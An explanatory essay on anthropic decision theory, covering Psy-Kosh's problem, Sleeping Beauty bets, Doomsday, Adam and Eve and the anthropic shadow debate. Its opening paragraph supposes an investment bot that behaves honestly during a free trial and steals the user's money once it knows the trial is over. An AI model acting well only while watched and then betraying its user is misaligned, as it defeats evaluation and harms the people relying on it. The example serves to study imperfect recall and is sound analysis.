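Berker and colleagues illustrate this with Alice, who is deciding whether to try an investment bot. The bot first goes through a free trial and then gains access to her money. If it can't tell whether the trial is over, trying to steal is risky because Alice may catch it during the trial, so it behaves honestly and both profit. If it can remember the trial, it would behave well until the trial ended and then steal the money. Alice foresees this and refuses to use it, so both are worse off.

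Forgetting can also leave a game with no stable outcome. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues describe a footballer who must choose a side twice before a penalty kick, forgets the first choice before making the second, and can score only if the two choices match. If the footballer favours one side, the goalkeeper will dive that way. If the footballer tosses a coin for each choice, the choices often fail to match, and picking one side for both would do better against a goalkeeper who is equally likely to dive either way. So no pair of policies exists in which each is the best reply to the other. But there is still a CDT equilibrium, in which both players choose at random, because the footballer can't gain by changing only one of the two choices. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) prove in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* that every finite game has an equilibrium of this kind.

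## Bets whose stakes depend on how many copies there are

Someone who forgets having faced a choice before is in much the same position as several people who want the same thing, face the same choice and can't talk to one another, so Tewolde and colleagues list team games alongside the absent-minded driver as examples of imperfect recall. The similarity also lets us study puzzles about copies using ordinary people. A LessWrong commenter called Psy-Kosh invented one such problem, and *Solve Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem* presents it as a challenge to readers.

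### Ten people and a charity

Ten people who all want to help a charity wait in separate rooms while an organiser tosses a fair coin. The organiser then picks deciders from among them at random, one if the coin lands heads and nine if it lands tails. Each person learns whether they are a decider, but not how many deciders there are, and each decider then says "yea" or "nay". If every decider says yea, the charity receives $100 on heads and $1,000 on tails. If every decider says nay, it receives $700 either way. If they disagree, it receives nothing.

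Judged ex ante, a group policy of saying yea is worth

0.5 × $1,000 + 0.5 × $100 = $550,

and saying nay is worth $700. Then one of the ten, Charlie, learns that he is a decider. This was nine times as likely on tails as on heads, so he raises his probability for tails to 90%. If all the deciders say yea, the charity now seems likely to get

0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910,

which beats the $700 for nay.

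Charlie is right about the 90%. One reader of the essay imagined an outsider who opens a single door at random and then answers for the whole group. If the outsider finds a decider, the right answer is yea, which is worth $910 on average. Otherwise, the right answer is nay. This policy averages $805, and UDT recommends it too. But if the organiser always leads the outsider to a decider's door, the outsider learns nothing about the coin and should say nay. The deciders as a group are in this second outsider's position, because somebody always learns that they are a decider.

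Charlie's $910 leaves out the cases in which he isn't a decider, which are half of the total. In those cases the coin is 90% likely to have landed heads, so a group that says yea earns an average of 0.1 × $1,000 + 0.9 × $100 = $190. The average of $910 and $190 is the original $550. Compared with yea, a policy of nay loses an average of $210 when Charlie is a decider and gains an average of $510 when he isn't. Paying Omega also meant losing money in one case to gain more in another, but the agent there knew for certain that it was in the losing case.

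UDT says nay. EDT says yea, because an EDT agent updates on being a decider and also takes its own answer as evidence of what the others will say. A CDT agent updates as well, but holds the other deciders' answers fixed:

| What any other deciders say | Charlie says yea | Charlie says nay |
|---|---|---|
| Yea | $910 | $70 |
| Nay | $10 | $700 |

If the others say yea, a lone nay ruins the donation on tails and earns $700 only on heads, which now has a 10% chance. If the others say nay, a lone yea is just as destructive. Everyone saying yea and everyone saying nay are therefore both CDT equilibria, worth $550 and $700 ex ante. (If everyone says yea with a probability of about 71%, that is an equilibrium too, but it averages only about $160.)

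The equilibrium a CDT group reaches depends on what its members expect of one another. If Charlie is sure that the others will all give the same answer, CDT recommends yea when he thinks that answer is more than 45% likely to be yea. If he thinks they will choose independently, he should say yea only if he thinks each of them is more than 71% likely to say it. CDT therefore permits the worse gamble but doesn't require it. If the ten can meet beforehand, they will agree on nay, and none of them will have a reason to break the agreement. Another reader compared this to agreeing to meet a friend at a pizzeria. Someone who notices a better one on the way should still go to the agreed place, because the friend will be there.

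### What Sleeping Beauty should pay for a ticket

In the Sleeping Beauty problem, one person makes all the choices, and the coin determines how many there are. Armstrong supposes that at every waking Beauty can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Suppose the price is *x* and she adds up her gains over all her wakings, perhaps because she gives all her money to one cause. On heads she loses *x* once, and on tails she gains 1 − x twice. Before the experiment, a policy of buying is worth

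0.5 × 2(1 − x) − 0.5 × x = 1 − 1.5x,

so she should buy at any price below two-thirds of a pound. Now suppose she regards her wakings as separate people and cares about how well they do on average. Two gains of 1 − x average out at one such gain, so the policy is worth

0.5 × (1 − x) − 0.5 × x = 0.5 − x,

and she should pay no more than 50p.

These look like the prices a thirder and a halfer would pay, but both calculations use a probability of 1/2 for tails. Armstrong's essay *Anthropic Decision Theory VI* has a more extreme case, in which tails creates two copies who hate each other. Each copy's gain is the other's loss, so the gains and losses under tails cancel, and neither copy will pay anything for the coupon. They bet as if they were certain of heads, but that doesn't show that they are.

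An agent that updates needs a rule for assigning probabilities and a view of what its choice affects. A CDT Beauty counts only the coupon in front of her. An EDT Beauty counts two if the coin landed tails, because she expects to make the same choice at her other waking. The table shows the highest price each will pay.

| Beauty's theory | Gains added | Gains averaged |
|---|---|---|
| UDT | 67p | 50p |
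| CDT with SIA | 67p | 50p |
| EDT with SSA | 67p | 50p |
| CDT with SSA | 50p | 33p |
| EDT with SIA | 80p | 67p |

Two of the updating agents match UDT whether they add or average the value of their wakings. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) study nearly the same two pairings as alternatives to the best policy, but with generalised double halving, a relative of SSA, in place of SSA. The table also shows that we can infer little about a person's beliefs from the price they offer. Beauty might offer 50p because she follows UDT and averages, or because she follows CDT, adds and thinks that heads and tails are equally likely.

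This is why Armstrong sets anthropic probabilities aside. Counting how often Beauty is right doesn't determine what probability she should give heads, because if she always guesses tails, she is right in half of all experiments but at two-thirds of all wakings. What she should do depends on how much she cares about her other wakings and whether her decision determines what happens at them. People who seem to disagree about the probability of heads may instead disagree about one of these.

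The two pairings that don't match UDT can lose money for certain. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* discusses a pair of bets that catches EDT with SIA. With round numbers, Beauty can take a bet on Sunday that wins $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails, which is worth $1.50 on average. At each waking she can take another that loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails. EDT with SIA values the waking bet at

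1/3 × (−$19) + 2/3 × $12 = $1.67,

so she accepts it every time. On heads she ends up with $17 − $19, and on tails with −$14 + $12, so she loses $2 either way. UDT and CDT with SIA both refuse the waking bet. CDT with SSA falls for a different pair. At each waking it accepts a bet that wins $11 on heads and loses $10 on tails, and on Sunday it accepts one that loses $12 on heads and wins $13 on tails. Together they lose $1 on heads and $7 on tails.

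Armstrong's anthropic decision theory has to cover cases where, unlike in Sleeping Beauty, nobody exists beforehand to make a plan. In one, a machine creates one person if a coin lands heads and two if it lands tails. Armstrong assumes that a problem's origin doesn't matter if the agents, choices, outcomes and probabilities are the same, so the same two prices apply here.

For agents who aren't identical, Armstrong relies on a "self-confirming linking", a restriction on how two agents' decisions can combine that comes true if both believe it. For identical copies in a prisoner's dilemma, "We will decide alike" is self-confirming, because believing it leads both to cooperate. "We will decide differently" isn't, because identical agents who believed it would still do the same thing. An agent that follows the theory accepts such a linking with any agent that would also accept it, then maximises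 expected utility using the ordinary probabilities. Suppose each copy of Beauty has an independent 50% chance of liking the coupon's colour, which makes it worth 5p more to her. The copies can still rely on deciding alike when the price is below 67p or above 72p, but not in between. Armstrong leaves open how agents should choose between linkings that favour different parties, so he argues only that the theory is useful, not that rationality requires it.

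### Presumptuous philosophers and the end of the world

The same method applies to puzzles in which the number of people is enormous. In the Presumptuous Philosopher, a case from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, physics leaves open whether the universe contains a trillion observers or a trillion trillion trillion. A philosopher who accepts SIA announces that the larger universe is almost certainly the real one, and offers to bet on it at odds of a trillion trillion (10²⁴) to one. Armstrong assumes that one such philosopher exists in the small universe and 10²⁴ in the large one. (If there were exactly one in either, SIA would favour neither universe.)

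A UDT philosopher who adds up everyone's gains takes the bet at those odds, because a win in the large universe happens 10²⁴ times over. A UDT philosopher who averages the gains bets at even odds, as does a CDT philosopher who uses SSA and cares only about his own winnings. A CDT philosopher who uses SIA bets at the same odds as the UDT philosopher who adds up everyone's gains.

Armstrong thinks this removes the paradox, since a small chance of an enormous total gain can justify a bet. That explains the bet, but the philosopher still makes it in the face of strong contrary evidence. Suppose an experiment that errs once in a billion times indicates the small universe. The large universe would still be expected to contain 10¹⁵ philosophers who had seen that result in error, while the small one would contain a single philosopher who had seen it correctly. UDT with added gains therefore goes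 on betting against the experiment at odds of up to 10¹⁵ to one. Readers who found this absurd when it followed from SIA may not find it much more reasonable when it follows from adding up the copies' gains.

UDT and CDT with SIA can give different answers if the philosophers share a single stake. Suppose a charity gets $2 if they all say "small" and are right, $1 if they all say "large" and are right, and nothing otherwise. UDT says "small", which earns the charity $1 on average, while "large" earns $0.50. A CDT philosopher with SIA who expects the others to say "large" will also say "large", because he is almost sure that the others exist and that contradicting them would lose the money. Both answers are equilibria, as in Psy-Kosh's problem.

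The Doomsday argument applies SSA to the future of humanity. Suppose about 100 billion people have been born so far, and the final total will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion. A person drawn at random from everyone who ever lives is a thousand times as likely to be roughly the 100 billionth if the total is 200 billion. Someone who gave an early end a probability of 1% on ordinary evidence should therefore raise it to 91%. Schwarz describes a version in which a device will destroy humanity if an unmeasured digit of a physical constant is even, and will otherwise secure its survival for millions of years. The argument implies that people should be almost certain the digit is even, a conclusion he calls seemingly unreasonable. Under SIA, the longer future gains a factor of a thousand because it contains more observers, which exactly cancels the shift. *The doomsday argument and the number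 of possible observers* defends that answer.

To turn this into a decision, Armstrong offers an agent one of two coupons. Coupon X pays £1 if some event with probability *p* occurs and saves humanity, and coupon Y pays £1 if an unrelated event, also with probability *p*, occurs. An agent who adds everyone's gains values them equally. One who averages over all the people who ever live divides by the large total Ω if humanity survives and by the small total ω if it doesn't, so

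X is worth p/Ω, and Y is worth p × [p/Ω + (1 − p)/ω].

With the totals above and *p* = 1/2, Y is worth 500.5 times as much as X. A selfish CDT agent with SSA gets the same ratio because it thinks humanity has only a 1 in 1,001 chance of surviving. The averaging UDT agent prefers Y only because £1 raises the average more when there are fewer people, not because it expects extinction. This effect is peculiar to averaging, and a UDT agent that adds instead has no reason to fear extinction beyond the ordinary evidence.

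### Adam, Eve and the deer

Bostrom, in *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption*, tests SSA on the first two humans, Adam and Eve, who know that if Eve conceives, they will have billions of miserable descendants. A serpent tells them not to worry. He argues that, given that they are the first two people, SSA makes a history with billions more so improbable that the risk of conception is less than one in a billion, even though biology puts it at about one half.

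Under EDT with SSA, the couple follow the serpent's advice. CDT with SSA is less predictable, because the risk depends on what they expect to do. If they give probability *e* to embracing, the chance under SSA that an embrace would lead to conception is almost exactly (1 − e)/(2 − e). This is 50% if they are sure they will abstain, 33% if they are undecided and practically zero if they are sure they will embrace. If they would accept a risk of up to 10%, they will embrace when they already think it more than 89% likely that they will, and otherwise abstain, so being sure of either choice leads them to make it. Under CDT with SIA, the risk is 50% whatever they expect to do.

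UDT also uses 50%, because the couple's policy doesn't change how fertile they are. Whether a UDT couple abstains depends on its values. If it adds up everyone's welfare, the misery of billions of descendants outweighs any pleasure the couple gets. If it averages welfare instead, that misery counts for about as much as one miserable life, and the couple's pleasure barely affects the average if the descendants are born.

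For selfish agents, *Anthropic Decision Theory VI* replaces the embrace with coupons. One coupon pays Adam and Eve £1 each if they have no descendants, and the other pays the same if they have 10²⁴. The table compares this case with the other two. The CDT agents in the table care only about their own winnings.

| Quantity | UDT, adding | UDT, averaging | CDT with SIA | CDT with SSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
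| Odds accepted on the larger universe | 10²⁴ to 1 | 1 to 1 | 10²⁴ to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Value of coupon Y relative to X | 1 | 500.5 | 1 | 500.5 |
| Value of the "no descendants" coupon relative to the other | 1 | 5 × 10²³ | 1 | 5 × 10²³ |

So UDT with added gains and CDT with SIA agree on all of these bets. Each person's stake is separate from everyone else's, so the value of a policy changes linearly with the probability of accepting, and there is no lower peak where a CDT agent could get stuck. Psy-Kosh's donation depends on several answers at once, so its value can have more than one peak.

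Bostrom's other cases test whether an intention can seem to control nature. Adam resolves to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past his cave, which ordinarily has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening on a given morning. Under SSA, he can then be nearly certain that a deer will come. To expect ten deer on ten mornings, he would have to plan on about 10⁴⁰ offspring. Bostrom argues that Adam's resolution would be a sign of the deer without causing it, and that he would almost certainly be disappointed. UDT gives Adam no extra reason to expect a deer, since the policy and the deer are independent under the prior. Under CDT, too, the resolution would not cause the deer to come, even if SSA supplies the probabilities.

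A future world government, UN++, can try the same trick when it faces a 90% chance of a damaging burst of gamma rays. It resolves that if the burst comes, it will found enough space colonies to multiply the number of humans who ever live. If the factor is a thousand, SSA cuts the probability of the burst to about 0.9%. EDT recommends the plan to a government that accepts SSA. CDT rejects it, unless one's theory of causation counts the absence of a burst as an effect of the plan. In that case, Bostrom finds, the government should choose whatever it initially guesses it will choose. A UDT government that adds up people's welfare has no reason to adopt the plan unless the colonies are worth building anyway. One that averages welfare might adopt it, because a larger population spreads the burst's harm over more people.

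### A simple formal version

Benja Fallenstein wrote down a stripped-down theory for problems like these, called Simple Updateless Decision Theory (SUDT). It avoids the unsolved question of how to reason about logical links by stating the links as part of the problem. A problem consists of

- a set of possible worlds, *w*, each with a prior probability;
- a set of situations, each made up of everything the agent can see and remember when it chooses;
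- the acts available in each situation;
- a function, *o*(*w*, *f*), which gives the outcome of following policy *f* in world *w*;
- a utility for each outcome.

The agent chooses the policy that maximises

Σ P(w) × U(o(w, f)).

Nothing in this formula records which situations arise in which worlds, so an agent using it has nothing to update on.

Fallenstein applied it to an example based on a puzzle by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Omega makes a million copies of an agent and tosses a coin that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing heads. If it lands heads, all the copies wake in green rooms. If it lands tails, one wakes in a green room and the rest in red ones. Omega asks the copies in green rooms how the coin landed, then saves the world if they are right and destroys it if they are wrong.

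There are two worlds and two policies, and the agent chooses in only one situation, waking in a green room. Saying "heads" saves the world with probability 0.001 and saying "tails" saves it with probability 0.999, so an agent following SUDT says "tails". Described this way, the problem is identical to a counterfactual mugging with the same biased coin.

An agent that updates on waking in a green room gives heads a probability of 99.9%, because it was a million times as likely to wake in one on heads as on tails. SSA and SIA agree because the total number of copies is the same either way. If the agent also assumes the other copies will answer as it does, it says "heads" and will probably destroy the world. If disagreement among the copies destroys the world, CDT permits both answers, since a copy that expects the others to say "heads" will say it too, and likewise for "tails". Both are equilibria,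 but the world is saved with probability 0.001 if every copy says "heads" and 0.999 if every copy says "tails".

### Sharing the responsibility

An updater can avoid this mistake by claiming only part of the credit for a joint decision. Bostrom suggested the idea to Yudkowsky, and one of the readers who tackled Psy-Kosh's problem worked it out in figures. On tails, Charlie is one of nine deciders, so he takes credit for a ninth of the donation. Yea is then worth

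0.9 × $1,000/9 + 0.1 × $100 = $110,

and nay is worth

0.9 × $700/9 + 0.1 × $700 = $140.

These values are a fifth of the original $550 and $700, so nay is still the better choice and Charlie says nay. In the green rooms, the same rule divides the credit on heads by a million, which makes "tails" 999 times as good as "heads". The rule also lowers the price an EDT Beauty with SIA would pay for a coupon from 80p to 67p.

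The rule works because updating multiplies a world's weight by the number of people who make the decision in it, and dividing responsibility among them cancels that factor. But the rule is hard to justify except by its results. If eight other deciders have said yea, Charlie's answer determines whether the payoff is $1,000 or nothing, so on a causal view the whole $1,000 depends on him. The rule also can't reproduce UDT when the benefit lies in a world that the agent has ruled out. Once the agent learns that the coin landed tails in Omega's original game, the heads world has no weight, and an updater who shares responsibility refuses to pay.

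### Beliefs that nobody is betting on

Replacing probabilities with decisions leaves some people unsatisfied, because they want to know what is true. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* objects to choosing between SSA and SIA according to which gives the right bets. On that approach, Beauty would have to change her confidence in tails if she switched from CDT to EDT or became less altruistic, although neither change gives her any information about the coin. The essay adds that no other subject comes to mind on which a person's beliefs about the world should depend on their views about how to act.

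The essay also denies that Beauty's certain loss of $2 proves her irrational. If she can bind herself on Sunday, EDT recommends committing to refuse the waking bet, and she loses nothing. If she can't, she has to decide after waking, when the bet looks good. The philosopher Brian Hedden defends the underlying view that a person at different times is like a group of different people, who can harm one another without any of them being irrational. One reader replied that the essay's Beauty counts the second waking twice, once in her probabilities and once in her winnings. The reader compared her to a painter who has two recipes for purple, one that adds red first and one that adds it last, and gets the wrong colour by following both. This is a fair explanation of the 80p price, but it doesn't settle whether to drop the count in her probabilities or the one in her winnings.

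Scientists also ask these questions when no bet is involved. In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) ask how common life is in the universe, given that the only known example includes us. They multiply the probability that a reasoner with exactly one's own memories exists, which rises with the number of people like oneself, by the probability of being that reasoner rather than any other observer, which falls as the number of observers rises. The result is the proportion of observers who are like oneself. For example, someone born in Wales who knows nothing about the sizes of Wales and the United States should raise the probability that Wales has more people from 1/2 to 3/4. Brewer and colleagues argue that this method avoids SIA's bias towards crowded universes, and that the choice of which observers to include makes no real difference if the group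 is large enough.

A UDT agent can use the prior without ever assigning an anthropic probability. Armstrong would say that nothing is missing, because there is no further fact for such a probability to describe. This is plausible for Beauty, who knows everything about her situation except which waking it is, but less plausible for an astronomer who wants to know what is on other planets.

### Caring about oneself in particular

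As the Bomb case showed, UDT cannot represent indexical values, which depend on which person in a history is "me". Suppose an agent is about to split into copies A and B, and A will then be able to keep £1 or give B £3. Before the split, the agent wants A to give, since it has no reason to favour either copy. Once A knows who it is, it will keep the £1 if it is selfish. CDT and EDT can both represent this change in preference, but a UDT agent acts on the original preference and gives B the £3.

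Armstrong tries to fit selfishness into his theory and finds that the word is ambiguous. He labels the possible copies Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. On heads only one of them exists, with an overall probability of 1/4 for each, and on tails both do. Suppose Sleeping Beauty cares only about the physical person she is. A coupon at price *x* costs her *x* with probability 1/4, costs her nothing if only Snow White exists, and gains her 1 − *x* with probability 1/2, so she should pay up to 67p. But if she would regard whoever exists on heads as herself, because that person has the same mind, she loses *x* with probability 1/2 and should pay only up to 50p. The second calculation uses the same figures as averaging. Both calculations treat the two selfish copies' decisions as linked, which a causal decision theorist could reject.

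When an agent learns who it is also matters. In the coupon version of Adam and Eve, a selfish Adam who has always known that he is Adam values the two coupons equally. But if everyone were born fully rational and ignorant of their place in history, a baby would value the "no descendants" coupon about 5 × 10²³ times as highly as the other, because in a crowded history it would almost certainly be someone other than Adam and get nothing from either coupon. If the baby can bind itself to that rate, Adam will keep trading at it after he learns who he is. Otherwise, he will go back to valuing the coupons equally. *Anthropic Decision Theory VI* leaves open whether he should keep the baby's view when nobody could exploit him for changing his mind.

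A UDT agent can imitate selfishness by assigning the same fixed utility to every history in which it doesn't have its present experience. In Omega's game, this makes the heads world irrelevant, and the agent refuses to pay, just as if it had updated. But if an agent's choice affects whether it exists, the fixed utility influences the choice, and ordinary updating doesn't determine what that utility should be.

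Dai came to see all this as unresolved. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he lists indexical values among UDT's open problems and asks whether rival views about anthropic probability are just different preferences and, if so, where those preferences come from. An agent that could rewrite itself might give up its indexical values so that its future copies would cooperate. In the discussion beneath *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, Dai suggests that most agents might eventually do so, and finds it strange that the correct way to reason would be one that almost no agents use. The essay's defender replies that those agents would be keeping their predecessors' commitments, and that he has no predecessor who made such a commitment.

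## Games one may not survive: is survival evidence of safety?

In the cases with copies, a coin decides how many people are around to make a choice, but a catastrophe can leave nobody. Geologists can find traces of the asteroid strikes and eruptions that life on Earth survived, but no one would be here to find traces of one that ended it. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) give that name to the disasters that observers cannot find in their own past, and argue that the historical record therefore makes such disasters look rarer than they are.

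If survival is not evidence of safety, an agent that grows more confident each time it survives is making a mistake. In the simplest deadly games, UDT treats survival just as CDT does, even though UDT never updates. Both differ from an agent that does not learn from survival.

### The anthropic shadow

The basic model covers one stretch of human history, say a million years. An enormous eruption happens with probability *P*, and if it does, humans survive with probability *Q*. Suppose *P* is 0.5 and *Q* is 0.1. Given that humans are here to ask, the probability that an eruption happened is

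PQ / (1 − P + PQ) = 0.05 / 0.55 = 1/11.

The true probability is 5.5 times as high. Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, had already named this ratio the overconfidence parameter. It grows without limit as *Q* falls to zero, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we can learn nothing reliable from the past about events that would certainly kill everyone.

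Their warning is mainly about hazards that scientists estimate from traces on Earth, such as craters and volcanic ash. Nobody has found a crater from a 100-kilometre asteroid that hit in the last million years, but if one had hit, humans would not be here to find the crater. Evidence from beyond Earth largely avoids this problem. For example, astronomers can count the stars near the Sun and work out how often one is likely to pass close by.

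The warning also applies to Piet Hut and Martin Rees's 1983 argument that particle colliders should be safe because cosmic rays have struck the Earth and Moon for 4.5 billion years, at energies far above those of any collider, without setting off a disaster. Ćirković and colleagues object that if there had been such a disaster, no one would be here to observe it. Tegmark and Bostrom had already raised this problem in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005) and looked for evidence that would avoid it. If catastrophes often destroyed whole regions of space, most observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed fairly late, so they inferred, with 95% confidence, that such catastrophes are at least 2.5 billion years apart on average.

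Debates about the shadow tend to run three claims together:

- Survivors' records contain fewer catastrophes, on average, than the true rate would lead one to expect.
- Survivors should not become more confident that they are safe because they have survived.
- Nothing that a player learns during a deadly game can change its best strategy.

One can accept the claim about records and reject the other two.

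### A device that may kill its user

An agent has a device that is safe with probability 1/2. If it isn't safe, each use kills the agent with probability 1/2. The agent can use the device at most twice. Each use the agent survives adds 1 to its utility, and death subtracts *D*.

The first use kills with probability 1/4. Taken alone, it is worth 3/4 − D/4, so it is a good bet if *D* is below 3. An agent that survives can update its probability that the device is safe to 2/3, because a safe device was certain not to kill it and a dangerous one had a 1/2 chance of killing it. The second use therefore kills with probability 1/6 and is worth 5/6 − D/6, so it is a good bet if *D* is below 5.

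UDT compares whole policies under the prior. A plan to use the device twice is worth

(3/4 − D/4) + 3/4 × (5/6 − D/6) = (11 − 3D)/8,

which is positive if *D* is below about 3.67. When *D* is between 3 and 3.67, the first use loses on its own but is worth the risk for the sake of the second. A CDT agent that looks ahead makes the same calculation. The last column of the table is for an agent that still thinks the device is 50% likely to be safe after surviving.

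| Cost of death | UDT and CDT, before starting | UDT and CDT, after one survival | Agent that ignores survival, after one use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | Use it twice | Continue | Continue |
| 3.5 | Use it twice | Continue | Stop |
| 4.5 | Leave it alone | Continue | Stop |
| 5.5 | Leave it alone | Stop | Stop |

When the loss from dying is 4.5, the agent should not start, but if somebody forces it through the first use, it should continue. If there was some prior chance of being forced, UDT's policy already includes the instruction to continue.

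UDT and CDT agree because the case meets the conditions for agreement set out at the start. A fatal first use subtracts *D* from the score, whatever the agent would have done had it survived. The rest of the sum covers only histories in which the agent is alive to choose again. A UDT agent never calculates the 2/3, but it gives dangerous devices half the weight of safe ones in this part of the sum, because they have killed half their users.

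Ignoring survival as evidence does more harm in a longer game. If the agent can use the device ten times, planning to do so is worthwhile for any *D* up to about 11. An agent that never learns from its survival expects a net loss from every use once *D* is above 3, so it never starts.

Learning from survival is also right when the agent itself gains nothing from it. Suppose that in each round a friend receives $1,000 minus $1,000 times the squared error of the agent's forecast of its own death, whether or not the agent dies. After seven survivals, an agent that updates puts the chance of dying on the next use at 1 in 258, while one that ignores survival still puts it at 1 in 4. Forecasting 1 in 4 in that round alone lowers the friend's total payment, as expected before the first round, by about $30. An agent that fixed all its forecasts in advance would therefore choose the ones that updating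 gives.

The best policy also doesn't depend on the fact that the loser dies. Suppose a fatal use instead left the agent conscious but unable to act, with the same total loss *D*. Each policy would keep its score, so the best policy would not change, even though the agent would now always be able to observe the result.

The Cold War is a real case of this kind. *Anthropics made easy?* says that our survival is obviously evidence that it was less dangerous. If someone initially thought it equally likely that the conflict had a 99% or a 10% chance of wiping out humanity, survival would make the 10% figure 90 times as likely as the 99% figure.

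### Why the record is still a fair guide

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) accepts that survivors tend to find fewer past catastrophes than the true rate would suggest. If an eruption happens in half of all periods and only one eruption in ten is survivable, survivors will find eruptions in about 1/11 of their past periods. But this calculation assumes the eruption rate, which survivors have to infer from their record.

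Suppose they look back over 110 periods and find 10 eruptions. They know that each had a 90% chance of ending life. The table compares a true rate of 1/2 with a true rate of 1/11, the frequency they observe.

| Evidence | Rate it favours | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Life survived all 110 periods | 1/11 | 3 × 10²⁴ to 1 |
| Given survival, there were 10 eruptions | 1/2 | 840,000 to 1 |
| Both together | 1/11 | 3.6 × 10¹⁸ to 1 |

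The shadow is the effect in the middle row. It is real, but correcting for it alone ignores the much stronger evidence in the top row, which Thomas identifies as base-rate neglect. A shorter argument gives the same answer. Once the survivors know that there were 10 eruptions, the chance that none was fatal is 0.1¹⁰ whatever the rate, so their survival is no further evidence about the rate.

Toby Crisford had made a similar argument in *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022), imagining eruptions that never kill anyone but sometimes turn the sky permanently green. People who still have a blue sky have, on average, had fewer eruptions than the true rate would suggest. But a blue sky is also evidence of a low rate, and the two effects cancel exactly.

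A defender of the anthropic shadow can reply that people could live under a green sky, whereas nobody can observe their own extinction. Thomas answers by introducing Jill, a Martian whose existence never depended on what happened on Earth. She studies the Earth's record and reasonably concludes that eruptions are rare. Jack, who lives on Earth, knows everything she knows about both planets. Their evidence differs only in that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill. Neither fact is more likely on one eruption rate than on another, so Jack should also conclude that eruptions are rare.

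Some selection effects make evidence worthless. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns little about the diet from their long lives, because he would have found centenarians whether or not the diet helped. If he had chosen ten young people and they had all reached 100, he would have learned a great deal. Thomas warns that neither study matches Jack's position exactly, so the argument has to rely on the comparison with Jill.

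Crisford also shows how ignoring survival can lead to a bad choice. A player picks one of two guns at random, knowing that one fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. The player survives the first shot and must take another. Someone who has learned nothing from surviving should be willing to swap guns for a trivial reward. But a policy of keeping the same gun gives about a 50% chance of surviving both shots, while swapping gives about 1 in 1,000, because it guarantees one shot with the dangerous gun. Jonas Moss, who had defended the shadow in the comments, gave up the argument after this exchange.

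Thomas applies the same correction to published estimates. Tegmark and Bostrom took the existence of observers as given and reasoned only from when the Earth formed. If we also count the fact that our region of space has lasted 13.7 billion years, their minimum average gap rises from 2.5 billion years to about 4.5 billion. The same correction applies to humans, who have existed for about 200,000 years. People may have needed most of that time to become able to study their own history, but they were not guaranteed to survive that long. If the natural extinction risk were 1 in 14,000 a year, their chance of doing so would have been less than one in a million.

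### Whether SSA brings the shadow back

Thomas assumes that ordinary reasoning about chances can ignore how many people exist. Under SSA, that number sometimes matters, as in the Doomsday argument. In an online discussion of the paper (Rose 2024), Trammell and Lukas Finnveden worked out how much difference this makes. The following table applies their method to the deadly device, counting each user as one observer before the first use and as a second observer after surviving it. The last column shows when a CDT agent that cares only about itself would use the device again.

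| Rule | Chance of safety before the first use | After surviving it | Continues if *D* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | 50% | 67% | 5 |
| SSA, one user | 40% | 67% | 5 |
| SSA, many users | 43% | 60% | 4 |
| SSA, many users, counting only survivors | – | 50% | 3 |

With a single user, SSA initially raises the probability that the device is dangerous, because a dangerous device is more likely to leave the user with only one moment to be in. Once the user has survived, that reason no longer applies, and SSA and SIA give the same answer.

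The rows for many users assume that their devices are either all safe or all dangerous. Under this assumption, some pessimism remains even after users survive, as Finnveden found in an example with two planets. He expects the effect to be small in practice, since risks differ between planets and many observers may be unconnected to those risks. Trammell points out that these users still learn from surviving, and regards the remaining gap as a remnant of the Doomsday argument.

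SSA gives the full anthropic shadow only if we count just the observers who have reached the same point in their history as we have. Crisford considers this choice too arbitrary to support a conclusion about risk, especially because it is unclear which aliens would be at the "same" point. Trammell and Finnveden agree that Ćirković and colleagues don't argue for this choice.

UDT needs none of these rules. Its policy is to continue if *D* is below 5, whether it adds up or averages all users' results. So a CDT agent that uses SSA can disagree with UDT about a deadly game after all. Even when there is only one user, the two can disagree about whether to start, because SSA makes the agent less confident at that point that the device is safe. After the agent survives once, they can still disagree if other users' fates depend on the same unknown risk. Another participant in the discussion, quila,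 recommends much the same approach as UDT, which is to ask what each choice would achieve under each possible risk, weighted by the chance of being alive to make it.

### What a player can learn in time

In some games, including games in which nobody dies, nothing learned during play can change the best strategy. Suppose a player owns a vase worth $2 and a six-chamber revolver that is equally likely to have one or five chambers loaded. The player spins the drum and fires at the vase, earning $1 for each empty chamber. A bullet destroys the vase and ends the game, but the player can stop at any time and keep the vase.

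With one bullet in the gun, firing until the vase breaks earns $5 on average. With five bullets it earns $0.20. The average of the two is $2.60, so the player should start. A player with five bullets would have done better to keep the vase but can't find this out in time, because the only evidence for five bullets is a shot that ends the game. Every empty chamber makes it more likely that the gun has one bullet, so a player who starts never has a reason to stop.

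The player still learns from surviving. After one empty chamber, the probability of a single bullet is 5/6, and playing on is worth $4.20. If the vase were worth $3, the player should refuse to start but play on if somebody else had already fired one empty chamber. The device was similar when death counted as a loss of 4.5. Learning also matters if an opponent may secretly add bullets between shots. Each empty chamber is then evidence that the opponent hasn't, and a player who ignores this will stop too soon.

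Near misses can give a player better information than survival alone. Suppose half of all uses of the device set off a charge, which is a dummy in a safe device and live in a dangerous one. The chances of dying are the same as before. After a quiet use, the probability that the device is safe stays at 1/2, because a quiet use is equally likely with either device. An agent that hears a dummy go off knows that the device is safe. If *D* is between 3 and 5, UDT and CDT agents that have survived one use will stop if it was quiet and continue if they heard the dummy go off. The information also makes the first use more attractive, raising the highest *D* at which starting is worthwhile from 3.67 to 4.

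Will Howard suggested a counterexample in the discussion of Thomas's paper. Players survive a number of draws from a jar in which a red ball means death, then choose between one more draw and a fixed 10% risk of dying. None of them has seen a red ball, so after many draws, players who learn from survival will all choose to draw again, whatever is in their jars. Howard thought this made learning from survival irrational, but withdrew the objection after simulating the game.

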